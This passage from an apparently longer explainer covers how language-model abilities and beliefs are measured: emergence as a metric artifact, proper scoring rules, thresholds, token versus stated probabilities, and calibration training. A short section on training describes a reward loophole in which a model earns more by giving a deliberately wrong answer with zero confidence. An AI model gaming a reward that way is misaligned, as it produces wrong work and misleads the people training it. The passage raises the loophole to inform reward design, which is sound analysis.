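| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% |

Each row has one fewer wrong token than the row above, but almost all the gain in correct answers comes at the end. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so on a 100-question test it will score zero about nine times out of ten.

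In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this explained many of the reported jumps. They tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but when they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that would need correcting, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

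Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on an earlier list for BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade, which uses argmax. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score. The researchers also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they counted only images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.

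"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but it explicitly does not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) calculated how much an all-or-nothing rule can delay an apparent breakthrough. If a model's chance of error on one field of an answer is proportional to λ^(−α), where λ is the model's scale, requiring k fields to be right multiplies the scale needed to reach a given threshold by up to k^(1/α). For example, if the chance of error is inversely proportional to the square root of scale (α = 0.5), a ten-field answer could need a model 100 times larger than a one-field answer. They then tested weak to mid-level current models on a task with several fields. The exact-match score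 stayed near zero until one model suddenly succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly.

Multiple-choice questions are harder to analyze because the cut-off varies from question to question. With four options, the correct one always wins if its probability is above 0.5 and always loses if it is below 0.25. In between, the result depends on how the rest of the probability is split among the other options. A correct option with a probability of 0.4 wins if the others have 0.2 each, but loses if one of them has 0.6.

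In *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects the correlation between training compute and performance, using five families of models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy, which counts only whether the top option is correct, reduced the correlations further. The Brier score did not restore the relationship because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Switching from accuracy to a continuous score is therefore not always enough to make progress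 predictable.

### Jumps that survive a continuous measure

Some jumps remain after researchers change the scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and tracked their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure, showed the same turning point.

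The Brier score began to improve before that point, but a continuous score can improve smoothly without any gain in knowledge if the model's guesses become less overconfident. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question, picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 0.7, with 0.1 for each of the others. Its expected Brier score, summed over the four options, is 1.02. If it gives every option 0.25 instead, its score improves to 0.75.

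Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models with a variant of the Brier score that considers only the probability of the correct option relative to the listed ones. The jump in performance disappeared on a set of Persian questions but remained on MMLU and arithmetic. They then sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again, while performance on hard questions fell before it rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, so overall performance stayed flat until both were rising.

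One hard question was where heat "doesn't" flow from under the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct one. Models that learn to answer the simpler question, without "doesn't", therefore get worse on this one before they get better. Wu and Lo fitted the easy and hard questions separately, using only models below the jump. Their predictions of the later rise were better than those from a standard curve fitted to accuracy.

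The best evidence for real jumps comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained many copies of the same model with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that could do the task and a group that mostly failed. To rule out an effect of exact-match scoring, the researchers also used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, and still found two groups.

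They found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies, reset the last layers of each with a different seed, and trained them further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and others scored 25% or more. The copies' losses on the correct answers also formed two clusters.

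Their results support part of each side's case. An individual copy either has the ability or lacks it, so the jump is real. But the share of successful copies rises gradually with size, and so does average performance. Most published charts show only one training run per size, and that run will usually have the more common outcome. Such a chart jumps when success becomes more common than failure, just as argmax jumps when a credence passes 0.5. Zhao and colleagues also found one sudden change in the whole distribution, when models first became large enough for any copy to succeed, at a smaller size than the jump in the typical run. They used small or partly reset models because training hundreds of copies of a large one would cost too much, so their results don't show how often these patterns occur in frontier models.

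Averages over many questions can hide jumps too. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a model makes many sudden improvements on particular kinds of text during training, but at different times, so the overall loss curve looks smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. Both results show that a smooth average is weak evidence against a sudden change, though neither concerns benchmark scores.

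Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. BIG-Bench's emergence score divides the overall gain by the typical step between neighboring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score is 8.5, below the threshold in the 2023 analysis, even though the last step is 70 points. The 2023 count of emergent abilities therefore depended on its own cut-off. The survey also lists tasks that reportedly stay discontinuous under other metrics, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script.

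*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behavior reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. A sudden rise in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model has changed abruptly, so it is worth checking a continuous measure as well.

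### When a comparison at a cut-off is sound

A comparison at a cut-off is sound if the decision has that same cut-off. A caller either gets a police car or doesn't, and a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless. In such cases the recorded share measures what people will experience, and a graded score could make a useless system look nearly adequate. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that whether an emergent jump is real depends partly on what the metric means for mastery of the task, not only on its mathematical form.

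The researcher has to use the same cut-off as the decision-maker. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the model's probability of repayment is above 0.8. If the model assigns 0.6 to everyone in one group and 0.9 to everyone in another, the usual cut-off of 0.5 shows no gap, but the bank would reject the first group and accept the second. If the probabilities are instead 0.48 and 0.52, a cut-off of 0.5 shows the largest possible gap, but the bank would reject both groups.

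For most questions about what a model believes, no decision fixes the cut-off. A comparison is then sound only if the researcher also shows the full distribution of credences, so that readers can see how many items lie near the cut-off and what result another cut-off would give. Average credences can't replace the distribution, because a group with 0.6 on every item has the same average as a group split evenly between 0.9 and 0.3.

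Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, show why comparing model versions requires more than one measure of bias. They tested ten models on 279 classification tasks for label bias, a tendency to favor one answer, such as "yes", whatever the input. One of their measures is how far a model's average probabilities are from an even split, and another is how much its accuracy differs between items with different correct answers. After extra training to follow instructions, models had more even accuracy across the answers, but their average probabilities were often further from an even split. Reif and Schwartz recommend reporting both measures because an average lean of only 55% to 45% can produce a large bias in the recorded answers, and a lean that doesn't affect the recorded answers on some items may do so on harder ones.

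The continuous measure is usually better for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment with 25 sets of training data. In that experiment, likelihood-based measures made results on five benchmarks, including MMLU, more than 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the target computing power.

Researchers who can't see a model's probabilities can roughly estimate how close its answers are to a cut-off by varying wording that shouldn't matter. Guey and colleagues did this by opening and closing each call with different phrases, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", while keeping the temperature at zero. If a greeting changes the priority level, that call is close to a cut-off, and a change of level after a demographic swap may reflect only a small shift in the model's probabilities.

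## What a question format can reveal: scoring rules and thresholds

Varying a greeting can show roughly which answers lie close to a cut-off, but finding the probability requires a better question and a suitable scoring rule. Theorists study scoring rules by imagining an ideal respondent who has a probability for every outcome and always gives the answer with the best expected score. Language models need not behave this way, but the ideal case shows which answer each scoring rule rewards.

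### The best answer under each score

Suppose the respondent has to say how many strong earthquakes will hit a region next year. It gives a probability of 40% to none, 25% to one, 15% to two and 20% to five. Its best answer depends on the score:

| Score | Best answer | What the answer represents |
|---|---|---|
| One point for exactly the right number | 0 | Most likely value |
| Penalty equal to the size of the error | 1 | Median |
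| Penalty equal to the square of the error | 1.55 | Mean |
| Brier or logarithmic score on a list of probabilities | 40%, 25%, 15%, 20% | Full distribution |

The respondent's beliefs are the same in every row. Under right-or-wrong marking, near misses get no credit, so the best answer is the most likely number. Under absolute error, raising the answer reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, so the best answer is the median. Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, so the 20% chance of five earthquakes raises the best answer to the mean.

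On a yes-or-no question, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, the most likely value and the median are the same. A respondent with a probability of 0.7 for "yes" should therefore answer 1 under either of the first two scores. This holds even if the researcher asks for a probability. If p is the respondent's true probability and q is the one it reports, the expected absolute error is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

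Suppose a model assigns probability p to a statement and reports q. Its expected absolute error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. When p is above 0.5, this error falls as q rises, so the best report is 1. At p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.30. Absolute error therefore rewards a categorical answer even when the question asks for a probability.

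The Brier score avoids this, and the proof takes two lines:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a respondent believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The respondent can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q = p. Only an honest report therefore gives the lowest, and best, expected score, so the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule. At p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.30 for a report of 1.

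The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the respondent gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is lowest at q = p, but it penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.99 instead raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29 and the expected logarithmic score from 0.61 to 1.39. Reporting 1 makes the expected logarithmic score infinite.

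Both scores are penalties here, so lower is better. Some authors reverse the sign, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) warns.

### What one choice can reveal

A multiple-choice question does not let respondents report a probability. Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, give necessary and sufficient conditions under which payments can induce truthful answers to such questions. In their setting, the respondent picks exactly one answer about an uncertain event, and the payment depends on that answer and on what happens.

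Each answer corresponds to a region of possible beliefs, and a truthful choice shows only which region the respondent's belief is in. For a single probability, each choice must cover one unbroken interval, as Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia (2020) explain in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*. When both kinds of error are penalized equally, a "yes" covers the interval from 0.5 to 1, so it can't separate a respondent at 0.51 from one at 0.99, even if both answer honestly.

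The condition rules out some natural questions. Suppose a researcher asks "Are you sure, either way?" and wants "sure" from anyone with a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8. For any fixed payments, the expected advantage of "sure" over "unsure" is linear in the probability, so if "sure" pays at least as well as "unsure" at 0.1 and at 0.9, it also does at 0.5. No payment based on the outcome can therefore make the honest answer strictly best at every probability. Splitting "sure" into "sure it's yes" and "sure it's no" fixes the problem, because each of the three answers then covers a single interval of probabilities.

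With more than two outcomes, the regions must be convex, meaning that if two beliefs both justify an answer, any average of them does too. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) proves this for a very general class of questions. Therefore, no score can directly reward an honest report of a variance. For a yes-or-no event, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both have a variance of 0.09, but their average, 0.5, has a variance of 0.25. To measure a respondent's uncertainty, a researcher should ask for the probabilities and calculate the variance from them. Asking for a 90% confidence interval has a different problem. Many intervals contain 90% of the probability, and no score can make all of them, and only them, the best answers.

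Convexity is not always enough. According to an abstract from Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, the exact condition for a finite set of answers and outcomes is that the regions form a power diagram. Each answer in a power diagram has a reference point and a constant, and each belief belongs to the answer with the smallest sum of that constant and the squared distance to the reference point. Argmax on a four-option question meets this condition, with equal constants, but the region for "B" includes beliefs that give B anywhere from just above 25% to 100%.

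An option to skip narrows the range of beliefs that an answer could reflect. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one nothing and a skip 0.8, the respondent should answer only when it gives its top option a probability above 0.8. Most benchmarks give no credit for "don't know", so their answers don't show whether the respondent's confidence is above such a threshold. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* discusses a scheme that Shah and Zhou designed for paid online workers. Each right answer multiplies the worker's pay by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged and one wrong answer reduces it to zero. Answering and skipping have the same expected pay when the worker's probability of being right is T, so the worker should answer only when it is higher. This is the only truthful scheme of its kind that pays nothing to a worker whose attempted answers are all wrong.

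### Recovering an average from coarse answers

Kahng and colleagues were interested in totals, such as how many admitted students will enrol at a university. In their example, the university asks each student to choose "high", "medium" or "low" instead of stating an exact probability.

If the university divides the range into k equal intervals and counts each answer as the midpoint of its interval, the estimated average can be wrong by up to 1/(2k). With two choices, "yes" counts as 0.75 and "no" as 0.25, so the error can reach 25 percentage points. Asking more people doesn't reduce this limit. Midpoints can still be much more accurate than treating each "yes" as a probability of 1, which caused much of the distortion in the earlier list of 1,000 questions. Argmax recorded 80% "yes" there, against an average credence of 67%. Counting the same answers as midpoints gives 65%.

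Kahng and colleagues remove the bias by shifting the cut-offs at random. In the two-choice version, the researcher draws a cut-off between 0 and 1 for each item and asks whether the respondent's probability reaches it. A respondent whose probability is 0.7 answers "yes" 70% of the time, so the expected share of "yes" answers equals the average probability. This share has the same chance error as one computed from answers sampled at temperature 1.

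This could help when researchers can't set a model's temperature, but it requires the model to be able to compare its own probability with a cut-off such as 0.37 and answer accordingly.

### The Brier score as a sum of yes-or-no decisions

A researcher can also set a cut-off without mentioning probabilities, by stating the penalty for each mistake. Suppose the penalty is τ for a false "yes" and 1 − τ for a false "no". If a respondent gives probability p to "yes" being correct, the expected penalty is (1 − p)τ for saying "yes" and p(1 − τ) for saying "no". "Yes" has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is above τ. Equal penalties put the cut-off at 0.5. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, τ is 0.1, and a doctor should act on any probability above 10%.

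Now imagine asking for this decision at every cut-off between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the respondent goes wrong only at cut-offs above p, where it said "no". If the event doesn't happen, it goes wrong only at cut-offs below p, where it said "yes". Adding up the costs and doubling them gives

event happens: 2 ∫ₚ¹ (1 − τ) dτ = (1 − p)²

event doesn't happen: 2 ∫₀ᵖ τ dτ = p²

The Brier score is twice the total loss from yes-or-no decisions over all cut-offs, with every cut-off weighted equally. The logarithmic score is a similar total, but it weights each cut-off τ by 1/(τ(1 − τ)). A cut-off of 0.01 therefore gets about 25 times the weight of a cut-off of 0.5, which is why the logarithmic score is so sensitive to false certainty.

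Accuracy uses only the decision at 0.5. Two models with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 make the same decision there, but different ones at every cut-off between those probabilities. Asking for decisions at several cut-offs can therefore distinguish them. With cut-offs at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a respondent at 0.67 says "yes" up to 0.6 and "no" from 0.7, which places its probability between 0.6 and 0.7. If the respondent is known to be consistent, no more than four well-chosen questions are needed to find this range. Asking all nine also shows whether the respondent is consistent.

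### Nine decisions on problems with known answers

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used nine such cut-offs on language models in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They built problems with known correct probabilities, ranging from 2% to 98%. Each prompt contained a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and described a new case. The probability of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present.

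The researchers asked each model for a probability, told it that they would use a quadratic score, and explained that honesty gives the best expected result. In separate prompts, they gave it the costs of each kind of mistake and asked for a decision. They measured decisions by regret, the extra expected cost compared with the best decision, and split it into two parts:

- **Belief loss** is the regret that would result from acting on the model's stated probability.
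- **Optimization residual** is the further regret, positive or negative, from what the model actually decided.

Suppose the penalty is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a miss, so the cut-off is 0.3. If the correct probability is 0.4, the expected penalty is 1.8 for "yes" and 2.8 for "no". A model that gives a probability of 0.2 should therefore answer "no" by its own estimate, so its belief loss is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. If it answers "no", the residual is zero and the total regret is 1. If it answers "yes", the residual is −1 and the total regret is zero, because its answer was better than the one its stated probability implied. Sun and colleagues divide these figures by the largest possible regret, here 7, so that problems with different penalties are comparable.

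The table gives their results for GPT-5.5, averaged over the nine cut-offs. The last column is the share of cases in which the decisions switched from "yes" to "no" at most once as the cut-off rose.

| Features | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Consistent switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 90% |
| 3 | Medium | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 100% |
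| 5 | None | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 84% |
| 5 | Medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 100% |

With five features, reasoning removed most of the residual by making the decisions follow the stated probabilities, but the probabilities were no better, so the belief loss was almost unchanged. On easier problems with one feature or none, GPT-5.5 had zero regret at every cut-off when it reasoned. When it didn't, it made substantial errors, even though the task required little more than reading a frequency and comparing it with the costs.

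To find out why, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probability and the costs, without the table of cases. With medium reasoning, it always chose the action that the probability implied, but without reasoning it did so only 87.7% of the time. Some of its errors may therefore come from trouble using the costs, though Sun and colleagues note that the model may not have fully relied on the probability it was given.

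Other models switched less consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both with high reasoning effort, were consistent in more than 95% of cases even with five features. Llama 4 Scout fell from 100% with no features to 56% with five, and Qwen 3.6 without reasoning fell from 71% to about 45%. If a model answers "no" at a cut-off of 0.4 and "yes" at 0.6, no single probability explains both decisions. Sun and colleagues compared stated probabilities with those implied by decisions only in the consistent cases, so the good match they found for the strongest models is weak evidence about how to read the weakest models' decisions.

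Belief loss also depends on what counts as the correct probability. The prompts did not tell the models that only the number of features mattered, so a model could reasonably have based its estimate on past cases with exactly the same features. When the researchers used the frequency of outcomes in those cases as the correct probability, average regret across models fell by 18% with three features and by 25% with five. For GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, it fell from 0.021 to about zero on the five-feature problems, so its apparent errors of belief came mostly from a different, defensible reading of the data.

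### When the costs are unknown

Sun and colleagues could calculate the right cut-off because they set the costs. In most real tasks nobody states the costs, and a model may not adopt them even if someone does. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yamin and others, *Can revealed preferences clarify LLM alignment and steering?*, which found that models tend to default to their own preferences rather than the user's. So a decision that looks irrational under the stated costs may be rational under the costs the model is using.

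The medical tests by Yamin and colleagues described earlier avoid this problem because they don't assume how bad each kind of error is. Their first condition is that the decision should add no information beyond the stated probability, and all 16 combinations of model and task failed it. The size of the failure varied by both model and task. Using the decision as well as the probability reduced prediction error by an average of 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever in children. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't fix the failure.

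Their second condition is that decisions should move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. With three possible actions (diagnose, rule out or defer), one action can become more common and then less common while still meeting this condition. For example, a model might rule out a disease at low probabilities, defer at middle ones and diagnose at high ones. The researchers therefore sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability and searched for any set of relative values for the three actions that was consistent with the changes from group to group.

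The models did better on this test. In nine of the 16 combinations, decisions clearly moved in the right direction. Six more were compatible with the condition but inconclusive, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated it. So the stated probabilities guide decisions in most cases, though they leave something out.

Both conditions are necessary. A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would meet the first condition, because its actions would carry no information about the patient. Yamin and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about costs or access to a model's internals, nothing beyond these two conditions can be tested in a single task. Any model that meets both behaves exactly like some roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities.

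A model can satisfy both conditions and still give inconsistent probabilities. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had an illness. They then asked for the probability of each value of another patient characteristic, and the probability of the illness given each value. The average of these conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each value is, should equal the first answer. The difference between the two was typically much larger for the models than for a simple statistical predictor, and models that did well on the decision tests were not reliably better on this one.

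### Why naming a score may change nothing

The theory of scoring rules assumes that the respondent wants a good score, which is why experimenters pay human subjects. Mentioning a Brier score in a prompt doesn't reward a language model, and in an ordinary test the model never receives a score. Even if it did, nobody knows whether it would prefer a better one. Yamin and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation and hard to justify assumptions about what it values.

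They also compared plainly asking for a probability with asking for one while telling the model that the researchers would score its answer by squared error. The table shows the standard deviation of answers to the plain prompt across repeated runs and the typical (root-mean-square) difference between answers to the two prompts, both averaged over the four medical tasks.

| Model | Variation between runs | Difference between prompts |
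|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

For the first three rows, naming the score made no difference beyond ordinary variation. The models may already have been giving their best estimates, or they may have ignored the announcement. Llama 4 Scout's answers moved by about 22 percentage points, but that alone doesn't show that they became more honest. The model may just be sensitive to wording.

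Telling the model that it will be scored by absolute error would be a sharper test. A model that optimized its score would then report only 0 or 1, while one that gave its best estimate would report the same probability as before. Yamin and colleagues wrote a prompt of this kind, but their tabulated comparison covers only squared error.

Despite this objection, a researcher can use a proper score such as the Brier score to evaluate models' probabilities and compare them, whatever produced them. But the researcher can't infer that a probability is sincere just because the prompt named a proper score.

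### Training on the score

Training is different because the score affects the model. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the program rewards only right answers, it favors the most likely answer and gives the model no incentive to express doubt, just as right-or-wrong marking does.

A developer might therefore add a reward for accurate confidence, but this can backfire. Suppose a model answers a question and states a probability q that its answer is right. If the only reward is a low Brier score on q, the model can do perfectly by giving an answer that is obviously wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Rewarding correctness as well can prevent this. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the reward be c − w(q − c)², where w is the weight on the Brier score. An honest model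 whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − wp(1 − p)

The most likely answer is guaranteed to have the highest expected reward when the weight w is at most 1, but not when w is larger. With w = 1, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, the answer's chance of being right. With w = 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12, so a model would score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

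*How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?* (2026) offers a more general solution for experiments that ask people both to perform a task and to report a belief about it. The experimenter asks what subjects would expect for each answer they could have chosen, not just the one they chose. In a multiple-choice test, this means asking how likely each option is to be right. Scoring the beliefs then gives subjects no reason to choose a worse answer.

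Sun and colleagues tested how training on each kind of score affects a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They rewarded one version with 1 minus the squared gap between its stated probability and the correct one, rewarded another only for good decisions, and trained a third with each reward on half of its examples. Besides the tables of past cases, the tasks included forecasting severe hail from a description of the weather and judging from a clinical note whether a patient had a respiratory infection. The table shows the changes in regret when the researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. Negative figures are improvements.

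| Training | Hail: belief loss | Hail: total regret | Clinical: belief loss | Clinical: total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.079 | −0.025 |
| Decisions only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.035 | −0.180 |
| Half of each | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.069 | −0.153 |

Training on probabilities made the stated probabilities much more accurate but barely improved the decisions. Training on decisions did the reverse. On the hail task, the decisions of the model trained this way also matched its stated probabilities 12 percentage points less often than before. The researchers suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action without forming a better probability that it could report. Inferring this model's beliefs from its decisions would give a different result from asking for them.

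The gap narrowed when the model stated its probability and then made the hail decision in the same conversation. In this format, the total regret of the version trained on probabilities fell by 0.111 instead of 0.024. The pattern was stronger in a fourth version, which the researchers trained to act on its own stated probability. Its regret on the hail task fell by 0.122 in a single conversation but only by 0.008 in separate ones. Training another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on probabilities alone made its hail decisions worse in both formats.

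These experiments gave the training program the correct probability for each case, but developers usually know only what happened. The two-line proof shows that the same report is still best when scoring against the outcome. Doing so adds p(1 − p) to the expected penalty, and the model can't influence that term. Individual outcomes do make the training signal noisier.

Developers can thus make a model's stated probabilities more accurate by training it on proper scores, as Sun and colleagues did with small models and narrow tasks. Some of the gains carried over to new decisions. After training on the past-case tables with only four of the nine cut-offs, the version that practised both skills improved about as much on the other five.

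## Token probabilities and stated probabilities

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities, but most researchers study models that someone else has already trained. These researchers can recover a graded belief from a model by reading its token probabilities, asking it the same question many times, or asking it to state a probability.

| Readout | What goes in | What comes out | What the number refers to |
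|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | A prompt and the exact text of an answer | The probability that this text comes next | The chance of these words after this prompt |
| Repeated sampling | The same prompt, many times | The share of replies that give each answer | How often the model gives the answer at these settings |
| Stated probability | A question and a request for a probability | A number in the reply | The chance that the claim or answer is true |

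*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) used all three methods on multiple-choice questions. For token probability, Grimbly divided the probability of each option letter by the total for all the option letters. For repeated sampling, each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. For stated probability, a separate prompt asked for an answer and a percentage.

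Repeated sampling works even when a developer hides the token probabilities, but it is imprecise. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, an estimate from ten samples will typically miss by about 14 points. Sampling at a temperature other than 1 also biases the estimate. With two options, a temperature of 0.7 raises a probability of 0.70 to 0.77, so extra samples bring the estimate closer to 77%.

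The samples should also come from separate conversations. *From Drift to Coherence* had models write a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question. The models' probabilities drifted at first and settled only after enough answers.

### Three distributions for one coin

Wagner and Abend argue that token probabilities and stated probabilities should differ, even in an ideal model. Their example is a biased coin, say one that lands heads 60% of the time.

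When a language model continues a sentence about the coin, its probability for "heads" depends on how often writers use the word. That probability would equal 60% only if the training text consisted entirely of accurate reports of such flips, which it doesn't. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 study in which language models leaned towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

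A predictor rewarded for being right does best by always picking the more likely answer, as with the 100 yes-or-no questions. It should therefore give "heads" a token probability of 100%.

A model that reports probabilities writes "60%". Accuracy and honesty no longer conflict, because the question asks for the probability and 60% is accurate.

Pre-training fits current models to the distribution of text. Developers then train them on examples of good replies and reward them for individual replies, which favors putting all the probability on the best one. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model. The wording of a prompt can also change the task. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" follows in ordinary text. If a prompt instead asks for the most likely next word, the probability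 of "are" should be close to 1, provided it is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend criticize a 2023 study for expecting the same probabilities in both cases.

A token probability of 0.99 for "heads" is therefore compatible with a belief of 60%. Many studies have found that models' token probabilities are higher than their accuracy and have called this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend call that reading "a category error", because token probabilities aren't supposed to match accuracy.

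Their argument describes ideal models, and real ones fit it only partly. A perfect predictor would give every answer it chose a probability of 1, so its token probabilities could not help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Real models' token probabilities do help, and a common measure of how much is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On English exam questions, Grimbly found an average AUROC of 0.82 for token probabilities across seven models. These probabilities therefore carry information about how likely an answer is to be right, but answers with a probability of 0.99 are not guaranteed to be right 99% of the time.

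Wagner and Abend also concede that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities. They think better models could fix this, whereas correcting biases in token probabilities would require changing the training data or objective.

### Coins, dice and cards

Random devices make good tests because the correct probabilities are known. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten tasks, such as flipping a coin or picking a card, and told the models to reply only with the result. They ran each prompt five times, then repeated the test with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added to the prompts. The table shows the average token probability of the models' answers.

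| Task | Correct probability | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, "fair" or "random" | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, "fair" or "random" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Pick a card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.4 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both answered "heads" on every coin flip and "4" on every die roll. Asking for a random choice usually brought GPT-4.1 closer to the correct probability, but it made DeepSeek pick the seven of hearts every time. Yet both models described the correct distributions when they explained the tasks in words.

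A model that always answers "heads" when asked to flip a coin fails to simulate a random draw, but this isn't evidence that it believes coins always land heads. Wagner and Abend suggest that when a user wants randomness, a model should report the policy directly, for example "half heads, half tails". A program could then make the draw.

The DeepSeek model rolled "4" in all five runs of the plain prompt, although the average recorded probability of its answer was about 0.3. If 0.3 were the real chance, five fours in a row would happen well under 1% of the time, so the recorded token probability may not fully describe how the model arrived at its answer.

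Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, got a very different result for a die by changing the format. They gave models a text that described a fair die and stopped just before the number, instead of asking for a roll. Llama 3.3 70B then gave the six faces almost equal probabilities. But when the text mentioned an earlier roll, the distribution became badly distorted, with too much or too little probability on the number that had already come up. Wagner and Abend's argument doesn't justify this, because an earlier roll of a fair die gives a predictor no reason to prefer any number.

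The same researchers described a hospital worker called Sam and gave the model statistics on mental health. In surgical wards, where 18% of the staff worked, 8% of staff had burnout and 13% had anxiety. Elsewhere, the figures were 16% and 10%. Sam's chance of each condition is a weighted average:

burnout: 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%

anxiety: 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%

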